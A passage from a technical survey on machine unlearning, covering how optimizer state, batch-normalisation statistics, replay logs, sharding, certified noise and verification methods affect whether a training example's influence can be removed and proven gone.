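| Running statistics | Its activations enter the batch mean and variance | Fades as later minibatches update the averages |

Taking the example's own gradient out of the moments is not enough, because the example also changed the later gradients that went into them.

If the owner of a finished model will use it only to make predictions, they can delete the moments and the step counter and correct only the weights and running statistics. If they will continue training, they also need to correct the moments and the step counter.

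### Which run counts as "without it"

Suppose the one-weight model trains on the examples 1, 2, 4 and 3 in minibatches of two, again starting at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum. The weight ends at 0.485. The table shows four ways to train the model without $x=2$.

| Rule | Minibatches | Final weight | Effect of $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the slot empty, still divide by 2 | (1, –), (4, 3) | 0.395 | 0.090 |
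| Leave the slot empty, average over what remains | (1), (4, 3) | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| Repack, still divide by 2 | (1, 4), (3, –) | 0.388 | 0.098 |
| Repack, average over what remains | (1, 4), (3) | 0.525 | −0.040 |

All four runs use the same three examples, starting weight and learning rate, but they differ in whether $x=2$ raised or lowered the final weight. In the last row, repacking leaves the 3 in a minibatch of its own, where it counts twice as much as before.

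Qiao, Zhang and colleagues follow the first rule in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024). When an example drops out of a minibatch, they reduce the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which has the same effect as leaving the divisor unchanged.

When a deletion empties a whole minibatch, the optimiser can skip that step or take it with a gradient of zero. Under plain SGD without weight decay, the two are the same. Under AdamW, a step with a zero gradient still decays the weights, shrinks both moments, advances the step counter and moves the weights by what remains in the first moment. Ignoring weight decay, if a weight's gradient has been 1 for thousands of steps, the empty step moves it by 0.9 learning rates. If the empty step is the first of the run, the weight stays still, but the next example moves it by only 0.74 learning rates instead of 1, because the averages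 now include a gradient of zero.

None of these rules is correct in general. Repacking is closer to what a developer would have done if they had never had the data, while leaving the slot empty changes as little as possible besides the example itself.

### Replaying the run

The most direct way to erase an example is to return to a checkpoint from before its first use and repeat every later step without it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) presents a system that does this and matches the chosen counterfactual run bit for bit. The system leaves the erased example's slot in the batch empty, sums the loss instead of averaging it, and skips any optimiser step that has no examples left.

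The original run has to keep a log from the start. A graphics processor (GPU) often handles a minibatch in smaller pieces, called microbatches, and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. For each microbatch, the log records its examples and their order, the random seed, the learning rate, the step number, and whether the microbatch completed a minibatch. Unlike the log in amnesiac unlearning, it contains no gradients, because the replay recomputes them. For the largest model, the log was 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint of the weights and optimiser state.

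To delete examples, the system makes a copy of the training data without them, loads the last checkpoint from before their first use, and retrains from there by following the log. Wherever a deleted example appears in the log, the system inserts a dummy text and gives its loss a weight of zero. This preserves the microbatch's shape and the remaining examples' full contribution to the gradient. The method works because the tested models normalise each text separately. In a batch-normalised network, the dummy would still affect the mean and variance.

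Abdullah X tested the system on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights and on Llama 3.2 1B. The reference in each test was a separate run from the same checkpoint, which inserted the same dummies but still had the full dataset in storage. The weights and optimiser state matched exactly every time:

- after four different deletions from the smaller Pythia model
- after deleting a random 5% of the texts from the larger one
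- after deleting 400 of Llama's 4,000 question-and-answer pairs.

The replay and the reference share most of their code, so a bug in that code could affect both equally and their results would still match. But replaying each log with nothing deleted also reproduced the original run exactly, which is good evidence that the log contains everything needed for a replay.

On the smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X also tried two other rules. One drops the deleted texts from their microbatches without replacing them with a dummy, and the other repacks the remaining texts into full microbatches. The table shows how far the final weights were from those of the exact replay, measured as the length of the difference between the two lists of weights.

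| Texts deleted | Share of steps repeated | Distance after dropping | Distance after repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 early ones (0.1%) | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203 from the middle (1%) | 80% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203 late ones (1%) | 41% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013 at random (5%) | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The distances show only that the rules lead to different models. They do not measure leftover influence, because none of these models used the deleted texts after the checkpoint. Deleting 20 early texts produced about as much distance as deleting 1,013 random ones, which suggests that the distance depends mostly on how long the runs have to diverge. With a summed loss, dropping a text should in theory give the same gradient as replacing it with a dummy, so much of the distance in that column probably comes from rounding.

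### What replay costs

Replay saves little computation when the deleted examples are scattered. If $m$ examples appear at random positions in a single epoch, the earliest comes on average about $1/(m+1)$ of the way through, so replay has to repeat about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

of the run, even with a checkpoint just before that position. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. In the test on the larger Pythia model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

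Training for several epochs makes this worse, because every example first appears in the first epoch. With five epochs, deleting even one example requires repeating 90% of the run on average.

Abdullah X obtained exact matches only on a single GPU with fixed software and settings, and did not test training across several GPUs, where the order of additions can vary. Each test handled only one deletion request. The runs also started from published models, so replay could remove what a model learned during the logged run but nothing from its original training. Later checkpoints and backups may still contain the example or its influence, and their owner has to delete them separately.

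Exact erasure may not change a model's behaviour much. On the 400 deleted questions, the Llama model's scores had almost the same distribution before and after the deletion. Its learning rate had peaked at only $10^{-7}$, so it may have barely learned the answers. Abdullah X did not test the model on these questions before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much it had learned.

### Keeping examples apart from the start

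SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces retraining by limiting how far an example's influence can spread. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Within a shard, training adds the data one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete an example, the developer retrains only its shard's model, starting from the checkpoint saved before the example's slice.

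Training a separate model on each shard of the data prevents examples in different shards from mixing through momentum, batch normalisation or weight decay, because each model has its own weights, moments and batch statistics. Examples still mix within a shard, but retraining that shard's model without the erased example removes its influence. If the optimiser state carries over from one slice of a shard to the next, the checkpoints have to include it.

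SISA also saves less when many deletions arrive together. With ten equal shards, one deletion affects one shard, but 20 random deletions affect almost nine on average. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, adds that such methods can make the model less useful and require its owner to keep the training data. Newer systems apply the same idea to language models by keeping the private data in small trainable parts that the developer can replace separately.

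### Correcting only part of the state

Correcting the current state directly would take less computation than replay or retraining, but the correction has to cover the whole state. In the earlier three-step run with heavy-ball momentum, training on all three examples left the weight at 0.994 and the buffer at −6.14. Without $x=1$, they would have been 0.76 and −5.6, so correcting only the weight would leave that example's influence in the buffer.

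If we set the weight to 0.76 but leave the buffer alone, the model's predictions immediately match those of the counterfactual run. But if training continues, the buffer pushes the weight away again, and after four more steps the gap is 0.126, more than half the original 0.234. If we correct only the buffer, the whole original gap remains in the weight and shrinks only through further training.

Stewart tested corrections like these on online L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from a short list of recent weight changes, each paired with the resulting change in the gradient. In the main experiment, the optimiser processed a stream of 5,000 artificial examples, and Stewart deleted five of the first 500 at step 500. Each corrected run then continued on the same later examples as a run that had never used those five.

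Neither correcting only the weights nor removing only the affected entries from the list ever recovered the state that training without the deleted examples would have produced. Replaying a window of recent steps as long as the optimiser's memory recovered that state exactly in 33% of cases, and a window five times as long did so in 56%. Replay worked when the window covered the deleted examples, but failed when they were older because it started from a state they had already changed.

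It is less clear how much harm a partial correction does. In Stewart's overall results, correcting only the weights led to more than three times as much total error over the later steps as doing nothing. But in the separate results for the two types of loss, the error was within about 7% of the error from doing nothing.

These models had only 25 weights and convex losses. Partial corrections may work even less well in neural networks, where negative curvature can drive two runs apart.

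### Unlearning from the example alone

Most practical methods for large language models update the trained model using only gradients on the data to be forgotten, rather than using replay or shards. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual update to raise the loss on that data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call such methods local and show that they cannot reliably reproduce a retrained model.

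The earlier three-step run under plain SGD shows the problem, because its result depends on the order of the examples. The target in the table is the final weight after training in the same order without $x=1$. Each step of gradient ascent on $x=1$, at the same learning rate, moves the weight a little further from 1.

| Order of training | Trained weight | After one ascent step | After two | Target |
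|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.661 | 0.627 | 0.590 | 0.58 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.604 | 0.564 | 0.521 | 0.56 |

The first model needs about two steps and the second needs one. The gradient on $x=1$ does not show which model is which, so a method without access to the training order cannot determine when to stop. Each further step also multiplies the gap between the two models by 1.1.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with more weights than data. They train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders and then apply the same gradient ascent to both. The difference between the models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps. At most one of the models can then be close to any single retrained model.

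The idea was tested on five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Each model was fine-tuned in four stages: instruction following, facts about fictional authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and three local methods were then used to try to make each model forget it.

The results depended heavily on the order of the training stages. With gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 7.9 when the refusal stage had come first, but by only 0.18 when it had come last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the most recently learned data was forgotten most slowly. For some models, the change in mathematics accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

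The researchers reset the optimiser before each training stage, so leftover momentum cannot explain these differences. The models' histories must have affected unlearning through their weights.

The experiments included no retrained models, so they do not show which order brought a model closest to the target. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use the retained data, prepare for deletion during training or offer certified guarantees. Their result therefore rules out retrain equivalence only for methods that ignore the training history and use no data except the forgotten data. Replay avoids the problem by using both the history and the retained data.

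Many methods do use some retained data, alternating between steps that raise the loss on the data to be forgotten and steps that lower it on the retained data. If both kinds of step share a momentum buffer, their influence can mix. With $\beta=0.9$, a step on the retained data still applies 90% of what the previous forgetting step left in the buffer. *DualOptim* (2025) gives each goal its own buffer, and reports that this and an adaptive learning rate make unlearning more stable and more effective. Separate buffers prevent this interference between unlearning steps, but they do not undo the mixing that happened during the original training.

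### Covering the difference with noise

Certified unlearning accepts that the corrected model will differ from the retrained one and adds random noise to the weights to hide the difference. The guarantee uses two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $S$ of possible weights,

$$P[\text{unlearned}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\text{retrained}\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier for one model than for the other.

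Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, divide the task into two parts. They estimate the retrained weights and prove that the estimate is off by at most some distance $\Delta$. Then they add Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

In the earlier convex example with weight decay, the actual and counterfactual runs could be at most 0.1 apart. Hiding that distance with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.48 to every weight. For a million weights, the noise vector would have a length of about 480, almost 5,000 times the distance it hides. The guarantee is therefore useful only when $\Delta$ is very small.

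### What the proofs assume

One way to bound $\Delta$ is to follow the actual and counterfactual runs step by step. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) returns the model to a saved checkpoint, trains it from there without the deleted data, and then adds noise to it. Unlike in exact replay, the checkpoint may already contain the example's influence, which the noise has to hide. The proof requires plain gradient descent on the full dataset, gradients of length at most a fixed $G$, and a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move.

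Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend the proof to SGD. For a non-convex loss, and with the weights confined to a bounded region, their limit on the average distance is

$$\frac{2Gm}{nL}\Big((1+\eta L)^T-(1+\eta L)^K\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of deleted examples out of $n$, $T$ is the number of training steps and $K$ is the number repeated after the rewind. With $\eta=0.1$, $L=G=1$ and one deletion from 50,000 examples, the limit after 100 steps is 0.55. Repeating the last 50 steps lowers it by less than 1%, and repeating the last 90 lowers it by 39%. After 1,000 steps of training, the limit without any rewinding is about $10^{37}$, far too large to be useful. For a convex loss, the limit grows only in proportion to the number of steps not repeated.

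The SGD version also needs much more noise. It limits only the average distance, so its formula for $\sigma$ divides by an extra factor of $\delta$, which multiplies the noise by 100,000 when $\delta=10^{-5}$.

Qiao and colleagues estimate the difference in advance by applying the unrolled formula to every training example and storing the results. Deleting an example then only requires adding one stored vector and some noise to the weights. But the method stores one number per model weight for each training example, and its proof assumes plain SGD. In one test with $\varepsilon=100$, a small convolutional network kept 91.5% accuracy after 20% of its training data was deleted. The guarantee at that setting has almost no practical meaning, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

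Guarantees are easier to prove for simpler models. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) develop an unlearning method that uses curvature and prove that it works quickly for linear models, including logistic regression.

### Do any guarantees cover momentum or Adam?

Mu and Klabjan compare eight certified unlearning methods that use only gradients, and list none as using momentum or Adam. The methods use full-batch gradient descent or SGD, sometimes with clipping or a limit on the weights. Extending their proofs to Adam would require bounding the differences in both moments as well as in the weights. Stewart derives a noise level from the combined state of L-BFGS and suspects that other optimisers allow something similar. However, the proof assumes that every step brings any two states closer together.

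Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their proof uses only the point where training ends, not the individual steps. It requires limits on the norm of the weights and the size of the final gradient, and it requires the gradient and Hessian to be smooth. They trained their models with Adam.

But their limit on $\Delta$ is weak. The method estimates the retrained weights with one large step based on the Hessian, and adds a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian to keep that step under control. On CIFAR-10, increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the proven limit from 35,078 to 44, but the actual error stayed at about 26. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction shrinks towards zero and the basic limit approaches twice the maximum length of the weights. Any two models whose weights are within that maximum are at most this far apart, so the guarantee then comes entirely from the noise.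 Zhang and colleagues also set the smoothness constants by hand, because the true values are too hard to calculate. They acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds with momentum and Adam. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy already counts as certifiably unlearned, without further change. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients before the optimiser uses them, so momentum and Adam only process values that are already private. The developer has to choose this method before training and accept the loss of accuracy, and the guarantee weakens as more examples are deleted.

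The other proofs assume that deleting an example removes one term from the loss and leaves the rest unchanged, which is not true with batch normalisation. Both of Mu and Klabjan's papers include experiments on ResNet-18, which normally uses batch normalisation, so the proofs may not strictly apply to those models.

Layer normalisation keeps the terms separate but can still break the smoothness assumption. In a scale-invariant layer, shrinking the weights raises the curvature without limit, so no single value of $L$ holds for all weights. Capping the norm of the weights does not help, because the problem occurs when the norm is small.

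A certificate for the weights also says nothing about a batch-normalised model's running statistics.

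## Do stored batch statistics change whether a model seems to have forgotten?

Running statistics can change how much a batch-normalised model appears to have forgotten, but the change is small in most of the published models tested. Larger changes seem to come from stored means and variances that no longer match the weights. There is little sign that the statistics themselves retain the removed data.

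### How the statistics go out of step

A batch-normalised network makes predictions using running statistics. The software updates these when minibatches pass through the network in training mode, not through gradient steps. An unlearning method that edits only the trainable weights can therefore leave the network with statistics that describe activations it no longer produces.

Suppose a channel multiplies its input by a weight of 1, and the inputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The stored mean and standard deviation are then also 2 and 1, and an input of 2.5 becomes 0.5 after normalisation. If unlearning raises the weight to 1.5, the same input produces an activation of 3.75. Normalising this with the old statistics gives 1.75, so the next layer receives a value 3.5 times as large as before. Recomputing the statistics gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which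 brings the normalised value back to 0.5.

Updating the statistics during unlearning can do more damage than leaving them alone. *PURGE* (Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes image classifiers forget a whole class, so every minibatch of data to be forgotten contains only that class. In early runs on CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell to 21.6% within a few hundred steps. The paper traces the drop to these minibatches overwriting the running statistics.

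Stored batch statistics can shift quickly. With a common setting, each new minibatch contributes a tenth of the updated running average. If a channel's mean activation is 2 over all images but 5 for the class being forgotten, 22 minibatches of that class move the stored mean from 2 to 4.7. With a standard deviation of 1, normalisation would then turn an ordinary activation of 2 into −2.7 instead of 0.

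Jawandhia and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the batch normalisation layers in prediction mode throughout unlearning. They note that any method using single-class minibatches could fail in the same way. But their fix also changed how the network computed its gradients, so it does not show how much of the collapse came from the stored statistics alone.

### A test that leaves the weights unchanged

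Researchers often judge an unlearned classifier by comparing it with one retrained without the removed data. The retrained model's running statistics come only from the retained data. The unlearned model's statistics may date from before unlearning or have changed during it, and the published files do not record which.

Shen and Li (2026) measured this effect in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*. They recomputed the running statistics from 8,000 retained training images, without changing any trainable weights, and then measured accuracy again. They worked through the layers in order, so that each layer's new statistics reflected the changes in earlier layers. They used none of the 8,000 images to measure accuracy.

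The result depends on how the images are prepared. In an early version of the test, Shen and Li used the fixed crops meant for evaluation instead of the random crops and flips used in training. On a model that had not undergone unlearning, using the fixed crops lowered test accuracy by 2.55 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for the random crops and flips. Correcting the mistake reduced the largest average change for any method on MU-Bench, a public collection of unlearned models, from 5.02 points to 2.47.

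Shen and Li present the refitted statistics as a reasonable alternative to the published ones, but don't claim they are the correct ones. For ten models retrained without the removed data, refitting changed accuracy on the retained classes by 0.014 points on average. Refitting therefore makes almost no difference when the stored statistics already match the weights and come from retained data.

Few papers on unlearning discuss this issue. Shen and Li found 19 that compared a batch-normalised network with a retrained one, and only four of them mentioned stored statistics or batch statistics. One of these, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), warns that removing data changes the batch mean and variance for the retained examples, and so changes their gradients. As evidence that this effect is minor, it offers its method's good results on ResNet-18, but those results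 do not measure the effect separately.

### What moved in the published models

The test covered 263 saved models (checkpoints) from MU-Bench and a second public collection, Unlearning Comparator. Shen and Li included a checkpoint only if they could reproduce its published accuracies to within two points. They then refitted the 221 checkpoints from MU-Bench ten times each, with a different selection of retained images and different random crops every time.

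A checkpoint counted as moved only if its forget accuracy, the accuracy on the removed images, rose by more than 1.2 points in all ten refits. Shen and Li chose 1.2 because it was the typical spread between random seeds in MU-Bench's results. Of the 221 checkpoints, 47 moved, and in half of those forget accuracy rose by more than about 2.2 points. A margin of 1 point would have given 56 checkpoints, and a margin of 1.5 would have given 31.

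The table shows the average changes for the MU-Bench checkpoints trained on CIFAR-100. "Bad teaching" trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the removed images, "NegGrad" is a form of gradient ascent, and "random labels" trains on wrong labels for the removed images. The last row shows the original model before unlearning. The counts in the last column use eight refits per checkpoint.

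| Method | Checkpoints | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad teaching | 18 | +2.47 | +2.23 | +1.86 | 12 |
| NegGrad | 45 | +0.83 | +0.90 | +0.84 | 8 |
| Random labels | 8 | +0.35 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0 |
| No unlearning | 1 | +0.21 | −0.05 | −0.08 | – |

With bad teaching and NegGrad, accuracy rose by similar amounts on the removed images (forget accuracy) and on images that unlearning was not supposed to affect. For bad teaching, test accuracy rose about three-quarters as much as forget accuracy. Higher forget accuracy makes a model look as if it has forgotten less, but most of the change here looks like a general recovery from damage, and only about 0.6 points is specific to the removed images.

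A method's average change is a poor predictor of the change in a particular checkpoint. NegGrad's average change was reliably below 1.2 points, yet eight of its 45 checkpoints changed by more than that. The average for bad teaching is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.12 to 5.06 points, because its checkpoints come from only three variants of the procedure. Individual measurements are much more precise. One bad-teaching checkpoint rose by 3.83 points, and that figure varied by only about 0.06 across refits.

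Shen and Li found no reliable shortcut for predicting which checkpoints' results would change. The distance between a checkpoint's weights and the original model's helped in four of nine groups but was of no clear use in the other five. The test is fairly quick to run, though. Ten refits of one checkpoint took less than 40 minutes on part of a graphics processor.

### How often the verdict changed

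MU-Bench counts unlearning as successful if forget accuracy is within five points of test accuracy, on the idea that a model should do about as well on removed images as on images it has never seen. For one bad-teaching checkpoint, refitting the stored batch statistics widened this gap from 4.14 points to 5.73, so the checkpoint no longer passed.

Refitting the statistics can also turn a fail into a pass. Unlearning Comparator requires high accuracy on retained data as well as low forget accuracy. A model that had unlearned the class "airplane" failed because its retained accuracy was only 90.0%. Refitting raised this to 99.5%, and forget accuracy stayed at zero. The weights could still recognise the other classes, but the old statistics had lowered the model's accuracy on them.

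Twelve verdicts changed when Shen and Li applied the refitted changes to the published accuracies. Two stricter checks leave much less:

- Four changes were larger than 0.736 points, Shen and Li's estimate of how much refitting could move a model without any unlearning.
- Only two changes met this limit, held up against the published accuracies and recurred in all ten refits.

Both of these were MU-Bench models trained on CIFAR-10. The other two large changes were in Unlearning Comparator. Shen and Li did not include it in the ten-refit test, so those two changes were not put through every check.

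To see whether verdicts would change elsewhere, Shen and Li trained their own CIFAR-100 models and chose unlearning settings that put them near MU-Bench's five-point limit. Of 45 checkpoints, 20 moved by more than the experiment's margin of 1.87 points, and one rose by 13.26 points. No verdict changed, although the closest came within 0.2 points of changing. In most of these models, refitting raised forget accuracy more than test accuracy, widening the gap, but many were already over the limit.

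A useless model can also satisfy MU-Bench's rule, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong has similar forget and test accuracies. Shen and Li trained 40 models on photographs of house numbers, including some to which they had not applied unlearning. All 40 met the five-point limit, even though 19 were far less accurate than their retrained counterparts.

### Surviving data or stale statistics

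More worryingly, forget accuracy could have risen because the refit erased a trace of the removed images that remained in the original running statistics and was affecting the published results. Shen and Li tested this by changing which images went into the refit while keeping its size at 8,000.

The two comparisons covered the ten checkpoints that had moved most and the ten that had moved least. Replacing some retained images in the pool with removed ones, in the same proportion as in the original training set, raised forget accuracy by an average of 0.015 points. Putting all the removed images into the pool raised it by an average of 0.057 points, about a twentieth of the 1.2-point margin. No checkpoint's average change reached 0.3 points in either comparison.

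Accuracy might be too crude to reveal a change in the statistics, so Shen and Li also compared the statistics directly. They measured differences relative to the normal spread of each channel's activations. The published statistics typically differed from the refitted ones by 0.0054, while including all the removed images changed the refitted ones by only 0.0010. The difference between the published and refitted statistics was also larger in the checkpoints that had moved most (0.0081) than in those that had moved least (0.0029).

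In Unlearning Comparator, the checkpoints for the unlearning method CF-k keep the original model's running statistics, which still include the deleted class. Refitting those statistics changed the checkpoints' accuracy on the retained classes by only 0.05 points on average.

The house-number models provide the most direct evidence that outdated statistics can cause large changes. Shen and Li ran each unlearning method twice, once as normal and once without updating the running statistics. The two runs ended with identical weights wherever the weights were still finite, so any difference in their predictions came from the statistics. Further training on retained data alone gave 95.7% test accuracy with updated statistics and 86.2% without. That training never used a removed image, so outdated statistics were enough to cause the drop in accuracy.

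These results do not conflict with PURGE, where freezing the statistics fixed the problem. In PURGE, the layers also used the frozen statistics during unlearning, so the weights could adapt to them. In Shen and Li's experiment, the layers normalised each minibatch by its own mean and variance, and only the stored averages were frozen. The weights therefore adapted to statistics that the finished model did not use.

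The effect of the forget batches in PURGE is also compatible with the tiny effect of removed images in the refits. PURGE's minibatches came from a single class, whose average activations can differ greatly from those of the whole dataset. The MU-Bench checkpoints had unlearned a percentage of the training images instead of a whole class, and Shen and Li mixed those images with retained ones. In PURGE, the statistics failed because they described unrepresentative data, which would be a problem even if that data did not need to be forgotten.

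The removed images still have some effect on running statistics. In a simple average over 50,000 images, leaving one out moves the mean by about 1/50,000 of the distance between that image's value and the mean. Shen and Li found that such differences hardly affect the published accuracies when the removed images are a modest share of the data.

### Why another team found much larger reversals

Kalani and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch-Norm Illusion*, used the same kind of test and found much larger effects. According to Shen and Li, Kalani and colleagues trained models with nine unlearning methods, and refitting the statistics recovered up to 78 points of apparently lost forget accuracy. The effect disappeared in a control model without normalisation. Kalani and colleagues also prove that any gap the refit opens comes from the running statistics, because the weights stay the same.

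Shen and Li think both studies found the same effect in different kinds of models. Their count of 47 includes only MU-Bench checkpoints that had passed the benchmark's own test. Among models that had failed their collection's test, they also found large recoveries, including a rise of 58.6 points in accuracy on the retained classes. Kalani and colleagues' figure is for forget accuracy, however, so the two do not match exactly.

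The house-number models had a test accuracy of only 13.0% after unlearning by relabelling without updating the running statistics. Refitting those statistics raised their forget accuracy by an average of 79.6 points. The models had seemed to forget the removed images because they were misclassifying most images. A large rise in forget accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the change in test accuracy. If both rise, the old statistics had been damaging the whole model, whereas a rise in forget accuracy alone means they had been masking what the model retained from the removed data.

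Jawandhia and colleagues also have a refitting test, but it provides no further results to compare. Shen and Li report that the test appeared in the PURGE code on 24 June 2026, about three weeks after the first version of the paper, which does not mention it.

### Models that store no batch statistics

Models that use only layer normalisation or RMSNorm, including most current language models, have no running statistics to refit, so the problem mainly concerns convolutional vision models with batch normalisation.

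Other values fitted to data can still be stored with a model. For example, when developers compress a model to run on 8-bit numbers, they may use sample data to choose the scale for each set of activations. Shen and Li refitted these scales on retained data for 118 checkpoints, including 47 transformers with layer normalisation, and no checkpoint moved by more than 1.2 points. When they fitted the scales using only removed images, three of the 71 convolutional models moved by more than 1.2 points, one of them by 6.1, but none of the transformers did.

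## Can anyone verify that an example's influence is gone?

An outsider cannot confirm from a model's outputs, or even from its weights, that an example's influence is gone. They can check that the owner followed a stated procedure, such as retraining without the example, and cryptographic proofs let them do this without trusting the owner. However, the unlearning system described below has demonstrated such proofs only for very small models and plain gradient descent.

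### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What the checker needs | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weights close to a retrained model's | Both sets of weights | The two models behave alike, if the distance is small enough |
| Outputs like a retrained model's | Answers from both models | The two models behave alike on the inputs tested |
| Failed membership inference | Answers from the model, and often similar models for comparison | This particular attack cannot recognise the example |
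| Records of the procedure | A log or a proof, and a way to check it | The stated steps could have produced the model (log) or did produce it (proof) |

Thudi and colleagues point out in *Unrolling SGD* that close weights imply close outputs, because a network's outputs change continuously with its weights. But networks with close outputs can have weights that are far apart. Suppose one hidden neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and another has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 5. Swapping the neurons, along with their connections, changes no output but moves the list of weights by a distance of 5.1.

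The swap also shows that weight distance is a flawed measure, because swapping changes the distance without changing how much of a deleted example remains in the model. Rescaling the weights before a batch-normalised layer also changes the distance but not the outputs. Neither the outputs nor the weights show what remains in the optimiser state.

### Passing a test without forgetting

In the 2021 tests of amnesiac unlearning described earlier, a good membership inference score did not mean that the weights were close to those of a retrained model. This result is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only one score, one unlearning method and small image classifiers.

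A membership inference attack can wrongly flag an example the model never saw, perhaps because the model learned the same thing from similar examples. If a model retrained without a photograph would be 95% confident about it, an unlearned model that is only 50% confident may appear less likely to have been trained on the photograph, even though it behaves less like the retrained model.

Stronger attacks do not solve the problem if the model's owner controls its outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built image classifiers that kept their internal processing but produced outputs that made them appear to have unlearned. To fake the unlearning of a whole class, they changed only the final layer, and to fake it for individual images, they changed only the outputs for those images. Three kinds of output test, including a strong membership attack,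 accepted on average 97.0% of the class-level fakes and 97.7% of the image-level ones.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models, to test whether they changed more for the deleted examples than for matched retained ones. At least two of four measures of change must show this. The check rejected over 99% of the fakes and accepted 98.9% of genuine class-level unlearning runs and 94.9% of image-level ones.

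A model can still pass the check without matching a retrained one. Amnesiac unlearning leaves some influence behind, yet 94–99% of the models treated with it passed. When the researchers retrained a model but left out only three-quarters of the images in a request, it passed in 84% of class-level cases and 65% of image-level ones. The main image-level tests removed 10% of the training set at once, so they are weak evidence for requests to delete one photograph. The checker also needs the original model and a trustworthy way to run both it and the unlearned model.

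### Why one retrained model is a weak reference

The result of retraining varies with the seed and even with rounding. In the replay experiments, runs that all left out the deleted texts still differed by distances of up to 3.24. A distance of 3 from one retrained model may therefore be ordinary variation between runs that left out those texts.

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and accept a model that has unlearned nothing. Suppose the weights from honest reruns typically end 3 apart, while one example moves the weights by only 0.1 when everything else is fixed. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest reruns would also accept the original model.

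Comparing distributions of models, as in distributional attribution, gives a better reference but takes many training runs. Fixing the seed and the data order removes most of the variation, but the owner then has to retrain to get the reference and could release that model instead.

The difficulty disappears when retraining has a unique answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, certify final layers whose loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number $\mu$. If $L$ is the loss on the retained data, the released weights $w$ are at most

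$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}{\mu}$$

away from the retrained ones. For a convex loss, an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 guarantees a curvature of at least 0.1. A gradient of length 0.001 then puts the released weights within 0.01 of the retrained ones, and nobody has to retrain.

The certificate also has to account for rounding, which can make the stored equations drift from the exact ones over a series of deletions. Weights that solve the stored equations perfectly may then still miss the tolerance. For ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, Zhao and colleagues track this drift and include it in the limit. But they certify only the part of the model that can change, so if frozen earlier layers also learned from the deleted example, that influence stays.

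### Different data, the same weights

Knowing a model's weights exactly would not be enough to determine which examples produced them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, start from the fact that a minibatch update is an average, and different examples can have the same average. In the one-weight model, where each example's gradient is $w-x$, a minibatch of 1 and 3 moves the weight exactly as far as a minibatch of 2 and 2, so nobody can tell from the final weight whether the model was trained on the 3.

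A training log has the same weakness. In proof of learning, the owner records checkpoints and the examples used between them, and a checker recomputes the steps. The checker has to allow a small error because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. A false log could therefore pass if it named different minibatches that produce nearly the same updates. The scheme was designed to stop thieves who had only the finished model, but an owner who wants to avoid unlearning has every checkpoint.

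To show that such substitutes exist, Thudi and colleagues use the fact that averages vary less as minibatches grow. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single example's update, two random minibatches of size $b$ give updates within $2\epsilon$ of each other with a probability of at least

$$\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}\right)^2,$$

as long as the fraction is below 1. When $\sigma$ is ten times $\epsilon$, this is 81% for minibatches of 1,000. When $\sigma$ is 10,000 times $\epsilon$, the formula guarantees nothing until a minibatch has more than 100 million examples. A whole log also needs a match at every affected step. The theorem therefore establishes what happens in the limit of very large minibatches and leaves the ordinary case to experiment.

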